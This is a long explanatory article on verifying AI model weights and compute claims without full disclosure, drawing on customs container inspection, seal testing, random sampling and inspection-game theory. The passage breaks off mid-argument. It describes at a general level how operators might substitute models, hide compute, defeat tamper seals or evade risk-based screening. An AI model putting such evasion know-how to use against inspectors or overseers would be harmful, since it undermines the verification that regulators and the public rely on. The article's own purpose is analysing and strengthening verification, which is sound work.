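# Verifying Sealed Compute and Model Weights Without Full Disclosure

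## The problem of checking contents that must stay hidden

Verification without full disclosure means checking a claim about something without seeing the thing itself. Customs officers do this with sealed shipping containers, and nuclear inspectors do it with material and weapons whose details a state keeps secret. In the past few years, researchers have begun to adapt the practice to artificial intelligence (AI), where the hidden contents are the inner workings of models and the jobs that run inside data centres. They want governments, auditors and customers to be able to confirm a company's statements about its AI systems without obtaining the systems themselves.

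Suppose a company sells access to an AI model over the internet. Customers send text to its servers and receive text back. Outside evaluators have tested the model for dangerous abilities, and the company has published the results. The company says the model answering customers is the one the evaluators tested, but it will not hand over the model for comparison, because anyone with a copy could run the product without having paid to develop it.

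Outsiders currently have to trust a company's claims about which model it is serving. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, examined nine companies that serve their own models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and found that none published enough for an outsider to match the served model to the evaluated one. All nine give their models version names, but each company assigns those names itself. The Chinese developer DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" for nineteen months while the model behind it went through ten documented releases. Anthropic came closest to publishing enough. Its safety report on Claude Opus 4.7 states that the evaluations ran on the final released version, although some of the figures for dangerous abilities are the highest across several internal versions, including some without safeguards. A customer still cannot confirm that this version produced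 a given answer. One rater did the scoring and a co-author later audited the evidence. The study covers only what companies show in public, so their internal record-keeping may be much better.

Clearer reporting would help a little by making developers' claims more precise, but outsiders would still have to take those claims on trust. For example, *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reports on chemical and biological risk tests, asks developers to specify which tested version of a model was identical to the deployed one, or to make clear that none was.

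The statement could be false in several ways. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) lists four possible substitutes: a smaller model from the same family, a compressed copy that stores its numbers less precisely, a version with further training, and a different model altogether. The company may make the switch unintentionally.

An auditor could put questions to the service and compare its answers with those of the tested model. *CertClaim* (2026) reports that several such methods compare the service with the claimed model in a single reference set-up, so an honest company that changes its set-up appears to be cheating. Outsiders also tend to have only the ordinary user interface, with no control over the settings that shape an answer, and *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) rates checks on output alone as having limited robustness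 against realistic substitutions. Abraham and Bucknall also found that six of the nine companies have contract terms that forbid benchmarking or could plausibly extend to it.

### Operator and inspector

The operator holds the hidden contents and makes claims about them, which are called its declaration. The inspector checks the declaration without seeing the contents. Cryptographers call these roles "prover" and "verifier". In the case above, the company is the operator, and the inspector might be a regulator, an auditor or a customer. Under a treaty, the operator could be a government answering for the companies on its territory, and the inspector could be a rival government or an international agency.

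The inspector has reason to distrust the operator, who can benefit from cheating. A company can save money by secretly running a smaller model than the one its customers pay for. A state that secretly continues AI work it promised to halt can gain an advantage over states that kept the promise.

The operator also has reason to distrust the inspector. Harack (2026) writes in *AI Verification* that companies fear losing the insights behind their competitive advantage, and that states fear exposing weaknesses in their industrial and military systems. An AI model is a file, so an inspector could copy it without removing the original. Refusals are therefore hard to interpret, because a company protecting a trade secret and a company hiding a breach will both decline to open the file.

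*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a device that would monitor all the data entering and leaving a data centre. The device must prevent the operator from hiding significant amounts of information in the traffic and the inspector from using it to extract the operator's secrets. It would send the inspector only short codes computed from the traffic, over a line that the operator can watch.

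The inspector sometimes has secrets too. Harack gives the example of a test for knowledge of biological weapons, which may itself contain such knowledge. An operator who saw the questions in advance could also prepare a model to pass the test while defeating its purpose.

An inspector looking into a container can recognise a crate of rifles, but researchers at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative point out that a person standing in the same room as a computer learns essentially nothing about what it is computing without special tools.

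### Chips, weights and workloads

A modern AI model consists mainly of its weights, which are a very large collection of numbers, and code that combines them with an input to produce an output. Training sets the weights. A program repeatedly runs examples through the model, measures how far the output is from the desired one, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the difference. Inference means running the trained model to produce output, such as an answer to a customer's question. The weights normally stay fixed during inference.

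Training and inference both run on AI chips, processors that carry out huge numbers of multiplications and additions in parallel. Leading developers use thousands of them for months to train one model. A workload is any job on these chips, such as a training run or a batch of inference. One chip can switch between the two or do something unrelated to AI, so knowing where the chips are reveals little about what they are doing.

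An inspector might want to check four claims. The first is how many chips the operator has. The second is how much computation went into training a model, usually counted in arithmetic operations. A rule might require extra tests above some total, which would give the operator a motive to understate it. The third, from the opening case, is that particular weights are running. The fourth is that the declared jobs account for everything the chips did.

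Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, build similar claims into a framework for large-scale AI. Operators would confidentially declare the large groups of chips they own and what they use them for. The authors regard declarations of ownership as much less sensitive than declarations of use, which would contain the weights and the training methods. The inspector would then have to establish that

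- the declared workloads really ran as described;
- those workloads obey the rules;
- the known data centres did no other large-scale work;
- no large data centres or scattered collections of chips remain hidden.

An operator who wants to cheat will pick whichever of these the inspector checks least well, so Baker and colleagues treat the whole scheme as roughly as strong as its weakest part. For example, even excellent proof of which weights are running does little good if the operator can easily hide a second data centre.

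### Correct and complete declarations

A declaration is correct if everything in it is true, and complete if it leaves nothing out. Every scheme for checking hidden contents has to address both, and completeness is harder to verify.

Suppose that the company in the opening case can prove that a given answer came from the tested weights. The inspector then has only to check whether one answer came from one set of weights. But suppose the company has also declared that it runs no other model. It could be serving an untested model to a private client, or using spare chips at night to train a successor, and the proof about the declared answer would still be valid. To rule out these activities, the inspector needs to know where all the chips are and what each was doing the whole time, including chips that nobody has mentioned.

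*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes the same difficulty for a rule that covers a single model. Verifying a property of all the model's inference probably requires tight security around its development, because an inspector has to know about every running copy. The paper describes keeping the weights in a few monitored places, guarded against both insiders and outsiders, as the most promising approach.

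A check for missing entries can also depend on a separate check that the listed entries are true. An inspector might read a data centre's electricity meter to see whether the declared work accounts for all the power used. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) analyses this arrangement and has to assume that the declared work ran, since a power meter cannot confirm it. If the operator had invented part of that work, the electricity attributed to it could have powered something else.

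Nuclear inspectors learned from experience that checking what a state declares is different from checking that it has declared everything. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states keep their nuclear material in peaceful use, and for years it concentrated on material at declared sites. In 1991 it uncovered a covert weapons programme in Iraq, and in 1995 its governing board reaffirmed that inspections should verify both the correctness and the completeness of declarations, as the US Department of Energy (2021) recounts. The agency developed a further agreement, the additional protocol, which gives it more information and access to more places. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* gives the results for the 137 states that had both this protocol and a full inspection agreement in force. For 75 of them, the agency concluded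 that all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. For 61, it could conclude this only about declared material, because it was still evaluating whether there was undeclared material. An unfinished evaluation is not evidence that a state is hiding material, but it shows that completeness can take longer to verify than correctness. An article in the IAEA's *Bulletin* adds that the agency cannot deal effectively with the problem of undeclared material without a high level of cooperation from the state concerned.

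### Seals, hashes, commitments and attestation

A seal is a device or code that shows whether anyone has opened or changed something since the seal was applied. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) describes a physical seal as a tamper-indicating device that joins the movable parts of a container, so that nobody can reach the contents without opening the seal or breaking the container. Inspectors have to examine the container and the way the seal is attached as well as the seal itself, because someone could leave the seal intact and cut through a wall of the container. An intact seal also does not show what was in the container when it was sealed.

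For digital files, this problem can be partly solved with a hash, a short code computed from the data that in practice changes if even one bit of the data changes. Nobody can feasibly recover a model's weights from their hash. Replicate, a company that hosts AI models, identifies each deployed model by a hash of its contents. Abraham and Bucknall call this the strongest link of its kind in their sample, because an evaluator who records the hash during testing can check later for the same one. The evaluator still relies on Replicate to compute the hash from the files it actually runs.

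A commitment is a published code that ties an operator to particular data without revealing it. An operator who publishes one today can show the data to a trusted facility next year, and the facility can confirm that the data hasn't changed. The operator doesn't have to reveal all of it. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026), the operator commits to a record of the steps behind an answer and then reveals only a few randomly chosen entries.

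Attestation is a report, signed by hardware, of what code or data that hardware has loaded. It addresses the weak point in the Replicate example, because the report comes from the machine that does the work. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI's account of a meeting on AI verification, notes that attestation requires trust in the chip's designer and manufacturer and in how they handle the secret keys. It also reports that Anthropic publicly committed to developing a prototype that would sign a model's outputs so that others could trace them to a specific set of weights.

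None of these tools requires an inspector to look at everything. Detection probability is the chance that an inspection scheme catches a breach of a given size. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that if one record in a thousand is false, checking 3,200 records at random will expose at least one false record about 96 per cent of the time. The same check would miss a smaller fraud more often. The IAEA accepts that it cannot give absolute assurance and aims for credible assurance.

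### What different kinds of evidence can show

Some of the evidence that such methods work comes from customs services and nuclear inspectors, who have used seals and sampling for decades, and some comes from digital counterparts in everyday use. Records of use have a great advantage over any test because the cheats were real and had something to gain, but the records include only the cheats who were caught. For example, a list of violations detected by 1990 would not have included Iraq's covert nuclear programme.

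Mathematical guarantees cover even cheats nobody has tried yet, provided the guarantees' assumptions hold. The 96 per cent figure is exact if the inspector picks records at random and can reliably recognise a false one. It does not cover data leaving through a cable the inspector does not know about.

Harack describes a demonstration in which the non-profit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic ran jointly inspected code on private data from more than one organisation, and argues that the approach could work at scale today. FAR.AI, however, considers the underlying technology generally unsuitable for large-scale training or inference of the most powerful models, whose weights take up several terabytes of memory. The demonstration shows that organisations with secrets from one another can cooperate in this way, but further experiments are needed to determine whether the approach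 works at larger scales.

Expert judgement is the main evidence about systems that nobody has built. Baker and colleagues drew on published research and 18 interviews with specialists, and they outline a plausible answer to every implementation problem they identified. They also state that many of the technologies have not yet been built or stress-tested, and they released the study as a working paper before formal peer review. The study shows what experts think is achievable and where they expect difficulties.

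## What the inspection of sealed shipping containers has achieved

A shipper packs and seals a steel shipping container before sending it abroad, and customs officers in the destination country have to decide whether its contents match the paperwork. The shipper, the importer and the shipping line together correspond to the operator, and the customs service corresponds to the inspector.

The US Congressional Budget Office's *Scanning and Imaging Shipping Containers Overseas* (2016) reports that about 12 million containers enter US ports each year. US officers have the legal power to open any of them, but emptying a container takes time and holds up trade. They therefore check data, seals and images first, then open containers that still look suspicious.

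### From loading to release

After packing a shipping container, the shipper shuts the doors and fits a seal, usually a numbered steel bolt, then records the number in the shipping documents. Since October 2008, US law has required loaded containers arriving by sea to have a seal that meets ISO 17712, an international standard for mechanical seals on freight containers. *SAFE Port Act Seal Requirements and Container Inspection*, a guide from the freight company Noatum Logistics for its clients, lists the exceptions, which include tanks and open-topped containers. It also tells staff to check the seal's number, look for signs of tampering and inspect the container itself wherever cargo changes hands.

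A missing seal or a wrong seal number suggests that someone opened the container in transit. But checking the number can't detect drugs that a smuggler hid behind furniture before the doors were sealed.

The next check uses data that companies must send to US Customs and Border Protection (CBP). The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes the requirements in *Maritime Cargo Security* (2025). The importer and the shipping line must file electronic details of the cargo at least 24 hours before loading at the foreign port. The line must also file a stow plan, which gives the position of every container on board, within 48 hours of the ship's departure from its last foreign port.

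CBP uses the stow plan, which shows each container's place on the ship, to find containers missing from the cargo list. US Coast Guard staff who work alongside CBP told GAO that they often find such containers and alert the port. The check is weaker against a corrupt shipping line, because the line supplies both documents.

CBP then assesses the risk using its Automated Targeting System, which compares each shipment's details with police and intelligence records and with a set of risk scenarios. Analysts at a national centre and at the ports review the results and flag containers for examination. This can expose a shipment that matches a tip-off or has inconsistent paperwork, but is much less likely to expose contraband in a container with ordinary paperwork and a respectable importer.

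CBP also examines cargo less often for companies that join a voluntary programme and improve their security, including their handling of seals. More than 10,000 companies belong to the programme, and by CBP's count they brought in 51 per cent of imported cargo in 2023. CBP visits members to check their practices and repeats the check every four years. The programme lets officers concentrate on less familiar companies, but a smuggler who gets drugs into a member's container also benefits from the lower chance of examination.

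U.S. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) has arrangements with 61 foreign seaports, where its staff can ask local officials to scan a suspicious container before the ship sails and, if the scan shows something unusual, to open it. If the officials refuse, CBP can forbid the shipping line to load the container or can mark it for examination on arrival.

At the US port, the container goes past a radiation detector. Federal law requires this at the 22 ports that receive the most containers, and Customs and Border Protection's policy extends it to all containers. The detector can pick up radioactive material but not drugs or guns. Heavy shielding can weaken the signal, so an image of the container's contents is a useful second check.

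Most containers do not get that second check. CBP rates about 5 per cent of sea containers as high risk and inspects them with X-rays or gamma rays, according to a CBO summary reprinted by beSpacific (2016), a legal research site. That is about 600,000 of the 12 million containers that arrive each year. If an officer sees something odd in an image, the container may go to an examination station, where staff unload it. They seize any contraband and release the container if they find none. CBP lets most of the other 95 per cent leave the port based on their data and a radiation reading.

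### Tests of seals

Starting in the 1990s, a team at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, tested how well seals reveal tampering. An early paper, *Physical security and tamper-indicating devices*, reported that the team had learned to defeat all 94 seals it studied. Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco (2002), in *Efficacy of Tamper Indicating Devices*, extended the work to 289 attacks and again defeated every seal.

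Roger Johnston, who led the team, later published figures for 244 seals in *New Research on Tamper-Indicating Seals* (2006). He counted a seal as defeated only if someone removed it and then resealed the container, with the original or a counterfeit, without the inspector noticing. Cutting a seal off didn't count, because the inspector would see that it was gone. The team used only low-tech methods and timed one well-practised person working alone. The fastest attack on each seal took 1.4 minutes on average, and half of the seals took 43 seconds or less to defeat. The median cost of tools and supplies was $5.

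Expensive seals did little better than cheap ones. Each extra dollar added an average of 0.3 seconds to the time needed to defeat a seal. Some seals lasted far longer than average, though. A Los Alamos National Laboratory press release about the team's tests reported times ranging from three seconds to two hours.

These results are weaker than they first appear, because the team tried only a minority of its attacks on real inspectors. For 7 per cent of the 393 attacks in the 2006 paper, people who use or inspect the seals failed to notice the tampering in rigorous blind tests, and for another 7 per cent they failed to notice it in more informal tests. The team demonstrated or described about half to users, who agreed that they would work, and relied on its own judgement for the remaining 34 per cent. The seals also came from many settings, including nuclear facilities, and Johnston gives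 no separate figures for container seals. The paper is twenty years old and predates the US requirement for sealed containers.

Even so, the tests are good evidence that an intact-looking seal should not reassure an inspector much if the smuggler has prepared. The usual reply is that a seal is only as good as the procedure for checking it. DC Velocity's freight-trade article *it's in the way that you use it* reports the team's own conclusion that the type of seal matters less than how people use it. According to Johnston, 60 per cent of the attacks have simple, cheap countermeasures, which more often change how people fit and inspect the seal than the seal itself. He recommends that inspectors study the most likely attacks on the seals they use, handle samples of attacked seals and practise spotting the damage.

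I find no conflict between the reply and the tests. A well-trained inspector could catch many of the attacks, but the 2002 paper also reports that users almost never make the simple changes in procedure that would help. The value of seals in ordinary trade therefore depends on whether busy staff at depots and ports make those changes.

Johnston also proposed a seal that stores a secret piece of information and erases it on detecting tampering. The person fitting the seal chooses the information. A conventional seal has to preserve the evidence of tampering until an inspector arrives, which gives the intruder time to hide the evidence or fit a counterfeit. With Johnston's seal, the intruder would have to restore the erased information. His team built nearly two dozen prototypes, which he argues are cheap and much more secure than conventional seals. However, he is describing his own team's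 invention and gives no results from attacks on it by outsiders.

Better seals would not solve the problem of insiders, because an employee who packs the container or checks its seal may not need to defeat the seal. The World Customs Organization, which brings together the world's customs services, reviewed new tracking devices for containers in 2025. Its *Integrity of global cargo supply chains* (2026) describes the devices' promise but warns that conspirators inside the trade continue to compromise security.

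### What an X-ray image shows

Imaging addresses the main weakness of seals by giving evidence about the contents. The most common method sends X-rays through the container to detectors on the far side. Dense or thick material blocks more of the rays, so the resulting image shows how much material lies along each path.

The energy of the rays determines how much material they can get through. GAO's *Land Port Inspections* (2025) gives CBP's figures for the thickness of steel each type of machine can penetrate, a standard measure for such equipment.

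| Type of machine | Steel penetration |
|---|---|
| Low-energy X-ray | 4 inches (10 cm) |
| Medium-energy X-ray | 6 inches (15 cm) |
| High-energy X-ray | 11–13 inches (28–33 cm) |
| Gamma-ray | 4–6 inches (10–15 cm) |

High-energy scanners can image dense cargo such as machinery, but low-energy ones give better pictures of thin and light objects. High-energy rays can also expose people to too much radiation, so drivers generally have to leave their vehicles. Some newer machines scan the cab at low energy with the driver still inside, then vary the energy for the trailer.

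Rays that pass through a load may produce only a faint image of drugs or explosives, which are much less dense than steel. Backscatter machines collect the rays that bounce back towards the source. They show light organic material more clearly but cannot penetrate thick or dense objects. Many machines combine the two methods, since a truck may contain both engine parts and food.

An image shows shapes, positions and densities, but it doesn't identify a white powder. Officers who see an anomaly may bring in dogs, push a small camera into a fuel tank or measure the density of a door panel. If they find an unknown substance, they can test it with a handheld chemical analyser.

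Officers get the most from a scanner image when they compare it with the declaration. Pekassa Nsangou (2026), in *Scanner inspection of containers*, gives two examples from the port of Douala in Cameroon, where he works for the customs service. An importer had declared only vehicles, but the image led an inspector to other goods in the container. An exporter had declared sawn timber, which was exempt from duty, but the images showed squared logs. Neither cargo was contraband, so a search for weapons or drugs might have missed both.

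Comparing images in this way takes skilled readers, and there are often too few of them. Indian Customs began developing software to help in 2022. Utpat, Dhamanikar and Vijayakumar (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-based X-ray image analytics solution*, describe four models that work on the images:

- one proposes what the product is and how the tariff would classify it;
- one judges whether the load is as uniform as the declared goods should be;
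- one finds particular objects and marks their positions;
- one estimates the weight, to compare with what the declared goods should weigh.

An officer views the image alongside the software's results and decides whether the container is suspicious. Most containers never reach this stage, because India scans only the consignments that its risk rules select. The software has helped officers find firecrackers declared as miscellaneous items and cigarettes in a cargo declared as air fresheners.

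Utpat and colleagues, who work for the Indian customs authority, report a higher hit rate but don't give the figures. They define the hit rate as the share of the software's predictions that lead officers to an irregularity. Software that flagged only the most obvious cases would have a high hit rate while missing most of the smuggling.

### The law that requires scanning every container

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, US politicians feared that terrorists might put a nuclear weapon in a shipping container. Congress passed a law in 2006, and strengthened it in 2007, so that officials would not have to guess which containers were dangerous. The U.S. Code's *Screening and scanning of cargo containers* bars any container loaded at a foreign port from entering the United States unless someone at that port has scanned it with both an imaging machine and a radiation detector. The deadline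 was July 2012. The law also requires officials to screen all sea containers for risk and to scan or search the high-risk ones before they leave a US port.

Congress allowed the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), CBP's parent department, to extend the deadline for foreign scanning by two years at a time if at least two of six conditions hold. These conditions include too many false alarms, ports without room for the machines, and serious harm to trade.

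DHS used this power before the first deadline. In May 2012, Secretary Janet Napolitano told Congress that scanning every container would damage trade and that foreign ports lacked suitable space, according to FreightWaves' *DHS waives deadline for 100% box scans*. Her successor, Jeh Johnson, extended the deadline again in 2014. He called the department's ability to comply "highly improbable", according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Maritime cargo scanning mandate extended*, and The Loadstar's *US port capacity* quotes him as adding "even in the long term". A third extension followed in 2016, according to a FreightWaves article on lawmakers who still wanted the scanning to go ahead.

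The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, reports in *Scanning for Common Sense* that an earlier pilot scheme found full scanning feasible at Qasim in Pakistan, a port with little US-bound traffic. But the pilot also raised serious doubts about the costs and delays at larger ports.

Cost was the other obstacle. CBO estimated that scanning and imaging every US-bound container overseas would cost $12 billion to $32 billion over ten years, or roughly $100 to $270 per container if traffic stayed at 12 million containers a year. CBO found that imaging more containers at US ports would cost considerably less. However, this would give up part of what Congress wanted, because officers would detect a nuclear weapon only after it had reached a US port.

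Officials also objected that the law reversed the order of their work. GAO noted in an earlier report that existing programmes assessed each container's risk and then scanned the high-risk ones, whereas the mandate required scanning first. But GAO also found in that report that CBP had not done a cost-benefit analysis of full scanning. The officials had a strong case that the mandate was expensive and disruptive, but they had not shown that scanning only high-risk containers would catch nearly as much.

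### Scanners at the US land border

Congress later set a similar goal for the land border, and GAO has examined the results there in detail. Its figures show what happens when an agency tries to move from scanning suspicious vehicles to scanning nearly all of them. They cover trucks, cars and trains, so they don't measure how well seaports perform.

A law passed in 2021 required CBP to plan for scanning every vehicle and rail container at land crossings by 2027. CBP had traditionally placed its large scanners where officers send vehicles for a second inspection. It is now putting more of them ahead of the first inspection booth. Vehicles drive through the scanner, and officers, sometimes in a separate command centre, can read the images before the driver reaches the booth.

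CBP has been slow to install scanning machines. *Border Security* (Benedict, 2026), GAO testimony to Congress, reports that 52 of the 153 machines CBP had ordered were fully operational in February 2025. CBP expected to finish installing the rest in December 2029, and had estimated that it would need 434 machines for complete scanning. The estimated cost of installing one truck scanner rose from $1.3 million in 2020 to $4.1 million in 2023, largely because of construction work.

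The new machines have still increased scanning. Between fiscal years 2020 and 2024, the share of passenger vehicles that CBP scanned rose from 2 to 8 per cent, and the share of commercial vehicles rose from 16 to 27 per cent. Sabatino (2026), a senior CBP official testifying at the same hearing, said the agency was aiming to scan 40 per cent of passenger vehicles and 70 per cent of commercial vehicles at the south-western border by the end of September 2026. Trains are easier to scan because they can roll slowly through a single machine. Where CBP has rail scanners, it scans every container on the train.

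Installed scanners are not always in use. CBP wants each machine to be available 95 per cent of the time, but only 51 per cent of machines met that target in fiscal year 2024. Officials in all four regional offices with the new drive-through scanners told GAO that they sometimes lacked the staff to use them fully. CBP's plans also left out nine south-western crossings that carry almost 40 per cent of the passenger vehicles entering across that border. Three of the busiest have too little space for the machines.

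One of CBP's main targets for its scanning programme is to inspect all high-risk commercial vehicles and containers, but GAO found that CBP has never clearly defined "high-risk". CBP officials told GAO that they were unsure how the agency had meant to measure the target, so they had not reported any results. CBP agreed to define its targets. Until it does, neither Congress nor the public can tell whether the agency inspects every vehicle and container it should.

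### Near-complete scanning at Douala

The port of Douala went further than the United States. Cameroon introduced scanning there in 2005 with one mobile machine, which officers used on containers they had rated high risk. In October 2016, the government decided to scan imports and exports systematically. The port now has four large fixed scanners that can each process up to 100 containers an hour, and Pekassa Nsangou reports that they cover practically all of its containers.

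The exceptions are mostly containers that don't fit in the scanner, such as tanks, containers without a solid roof and oversized loads. Officers usually inspect these by hand, so a smuggler would gain little by choosing one. The port admits only scanned export containers to the terminal, which makes scanning hard to avoid. Slightly more export containers are scanned than shipped, which Pekassa Nsangou attributes to cancelled or withdrawn shipments.

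In 2025, scanner images led officers to almost 90 per cent of the declarations they had to correct in one of the customs sectors covering the port. This shows that officers rely heavily on the images and that the images expose many false declarations, but it doesn't show what share of all false declarations officers caught. The article reporting this result comes from a member of the service that runs the scheme, and it gives no figures for how many containers officers opened without finding anything.

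Douala avoids a major weakness of selection by risk, because a smuggler there gains nothing by using a respectable importer's name. But this leaves the people and software reading the images to find a few bad loads among many ordinary ones. The scheme also depends on machines that a private company operates. In the first quarter of 2026, the port went through what Pekassa Nsangou calls a "scanners crisis", and he warns that technical or contractual failures can immediately slow the whole port. He considers the overall effect on trade difficult to measure, although declarations for scanned containers took an average of about 1.2 days to process in 2025.

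I don't think Douala proves that the US mandate was practical. Cameroon had to equip its own port, whereas the United States wanted machines and cooperation in ports worldwide. The two schemes also have different targets. False declarations are common enough that Douala's officers regularly find them and collect the unpaid duty, which helps justify scanning everything. A nuclear weapon in a container would be catastrophic but extremely rare, so almost every scan for one would find nothing.

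### What seizure figures leave out

In fiscal year 2025, according to Sabatino, CBP used large scanners on more than 17 million sea containers, rail cars and vehicles. The scans led to seizures of 110,000 pounds (about 50 tonnes) of narcotics. Customs services usually present seizures as evidence that inspection works, but these totals, like other records of use, include only the smuggling that was caught. They do not show whether officers stopped most of the smuggling or very little of it.

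Changes in seizures are hard to interpret for the same reason. Seizures could rise because officers have become better at finding drugs or because smugglers are sending more, and they could fall because scanning has deterred smugglers or because smugglers have found better hiding places.

The figures also depend on where officers look. Sabatino reports that about 75 per cent of the drugs CBP seized at the south-western border, by weight, were found at official ports of entry. According to GAO, CBP makes the stronger claim that most illicit drugs enter the country through those ports. That may well be true, but seizures alone cannot establish it, because long stretches of the border lack the concentration of scanners, dogs and officers that ports of entry have.

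CBP's main performance targets cover how often the scanning machines are working and whether officers inspect everything they have selected. Even if the agency defined these targets properly, they would not measure how often officers look at an image of a truck carrying drugs and let it through. For cargo arriving by sea, GAO found in January 2025 that DHS had not fully assessed whether its combination of checks was effective, partly because the Coast Guard and its partners had set no measurable goals.

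Planting known items is one way to measure the misses. Utpat and colleagues describe software that inserts realistic pictures of contraband into images of real cargo to create training examples. Supervisors could use the same software to test officers, because they would know which images contained contraband. The test would measure only how well officers read images, not how many bad containers were never scanned because of their risk scores.

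Random inspection would show roughly how often the risk score fails to flag contraband. Officers would open some containers chosen by lot, whatever their score, and record what they found. If they opened 1,000 unflagged containers and found contraband in two, that rate would suggest about 23,000 misses among the roughly 11.4 million sea containers that CBP leaves unflagged each year, on CBO's figures. Two finds are too few for a precise estimate, but even a rough one would be more informative about the risk score than another year of seizure totals. The method works best for common offences such as undeclared goods. It would be almost useless for estimating the chance of missing a nuclear weapon, because officers could open thousands of containers at random every year and never expect to find one.

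## What sampling theory and cryptography can guarantee

Customs services cannot say how much smuggling they miss, because nobody knows how many containers carry smuggled goods. We can avoid this problem by assuming a breach of a given size and calculating the chance that an inspection scheme would catch it.

### Random sampling

Suppose that a share p of the items on an operator's list are in breach, and that the inspector picks one item at random. The check misses with probability 1 − p. If the inspector makes n such checks, they all miss with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the detection probability is

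1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 1 per cent of a list of 10,000 items are in breach, the chance that 300 random checks all miss is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent, so the inspector has about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one breach. This calculation is for checks drawn from the whole list each time, so the same item can be picked twice. An inspector who never repeats an item has a very slightly higher chance of finding a breach.

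If only one of the 10,000 items is in breach, an inspector who checks 300 has a 3 per cent chance of finding it. To have a 95 per cent chance, the inspector would have to check 9,500.

| Items in breach, out of 10,000 | Detection probability with 300 checks | Checks needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 29 |
| 100 | 95% | about 295 |
| 10 | 26% | about 2,600 |
| 1 | 3% | 9,500 |

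The length of the list hardly matters as long as the share in breach stays the same. With 10 million items and 1 per cent in breach, 300 checks still give a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one breach. Sampling therefore takes few checks when a cheat has to break the rules many times to gain anything, but it is nearly useless when one breach is enough, as with a nuclear weapon in a single container.

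The formula also assumes the inspector recognises every breach he looks at. If he recognises only half of them, p is effectively halved, and the detection probability in the 1 per cent example drops from 95 to 78 per cent. The Los Alamos tests of seals suggest missed breaches are a serious concern for physical inspections.

If the 300 checks find nothing, the inspector can conclude only that a breach affecting at least 1 per cent of the items would probably have been detected. The result does not mean that the operator is 95 per cent likely to be honest, because that also depends on how likely he was to cheat in the first place.

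### Why some checks must stay random

Inspectors often have information about which items are suspicious, and ignoring it seems wasteful. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 items are illicit and the inspector can check 500. A scoring system flags 1,000 items, including 80 of the illicit ones. Checking only flagged items would find 40 illicit ones on average, compared with five if the inspector chose at random from all 10,000.

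This advantage lasts only while the cheats don't adapt. If they learn what triggers a flag and avoid it, all 100 illicit items will be among the 9,000 unflagged ones, and the inspector will find none. Cheats can learn this without stealing the scoring rules, by sending harmless items through and watching which ones the inspector picks.

Chakrabarti and Strauss (2002), in *Carnival Booth*, made this argument against a system US airports used to pick passengers for extra screening. They described how a terrorist cell could defeat it, and concluded from statistical analysis and computer simulation that selecting by profile was less secure than searching at random. They modeled the attack rather than observing one, and it works only if the cell has members the system does not flag.

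The inspector can protect himself by reserving some checks for unflagged items. If he moves 100 of his 500 checks there, and all the cheats have moved there too, he has about a 67 per cent chance of catching at least one. Until the cheats adapt, he catches about eight fewer than he would without the reserve.

| Checks on flagged items | Checks on unflagged items | Average finds before the cheats move | Chance of at least one find after they move |
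|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0 | 40 | 0% |
| 400 | 100 | 32 | 67% |
| 200 | 300 | 17 | 97% |
| 50 | 450 | 5 | 99% |

The last row checks both groups at the same rate of 5 per cent. If every cheat can move freely between the groups, no other split gives the inspector a better chance of checking them. A cheat will choose whichever group has the lower rate, and with 500 checks for 10,000 items, at least one group must have a rate of 5 per cent or less. But real cheats can't always move freely. A smuggler may need years to build up a respectable trading history, so it makes sense to check flagged items more often.

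How much more often the inspector should check flagged items depends on the inspector's goal. *Researcher proposes statistical method to enhance airport secondary security screenings* (2009) reports that William Press, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, proposed a compromise for airports called square root bias sampling. Under this rule, someone 100 times as likely to be an offender is checked ten times as often. In the example, a flagged item is 36 times as likely to be illicit as an unflagged one, so the inspector would check flagged items at six times the rate, which gives the 200 and 300 checks in the third row. The rule minimises the average number of checks needed to find an offender when the risk scores are accurate and fixed. It was not designed for cheats who react to the scores, though it still performs well against them in this example.

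Game theorists study such problems as "inspection games", in which each side chooses its best strategy knowing that the other will do the same. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) includes a version in which the inspector announces a strategy in advance and commits to it. The inspector can publish the share of random checks without helping a cheat avoid them, as long as the individual choices stay secret until the last moment. Publishing the share may also deter cheating.

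### Deterrence

Avenhaus (2004) writes in *Applications of Inspection Games* that an inspector wants first to deter illegal activity and, if it happens anyway, to detect it as soon and with as high a probability as possible. Deterrence can work even when the inspector would miss many breaches.

Cryptographers traditionally planned for two kinds of adversary. A semi-honest adversary follows the rules but tries to learn secrets from the messages it receives, while a malicious one may do anything. *Security Against Covert Adversaries* (Aumann and Lindell, 2010) added the covert adversary, which is willing to cheat but does not want to be caught, such as a company, institution or individual that could not tolerate the embarrassment and loss of reputation. Under the paper's definition, the honest parties must detect any attempt to cheat with probability at least ε, called the deterrence factor.

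Accepting an ε below 1 can save a lot of work. In one of Aumann and Lindell's protocols, two parties calculate something from their secret data without showing it to each other. One prepares several scrambled copies of the calculation. The other picks all but one at random, has the first party unscramble them, checks that they are correct, and uses the remaining copy for the real calculation. With three copies, someone who corrupts one of them goes undetected a third of the time. Allowing for another attack, on the way the parties enter their data, lowers the guaranteed ε to one half. Raising it to about 0.9 takes stronger protection for the data and ten copies, roughly three times as many to exchange.

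Whether a given ε is high enough depends on the stakes. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft of a design for checking AI data centres, applies the covert adversary to treaties between rival states. On its account, an inspector deters cheating when

chance of detection × cost of getting caught > expected gain

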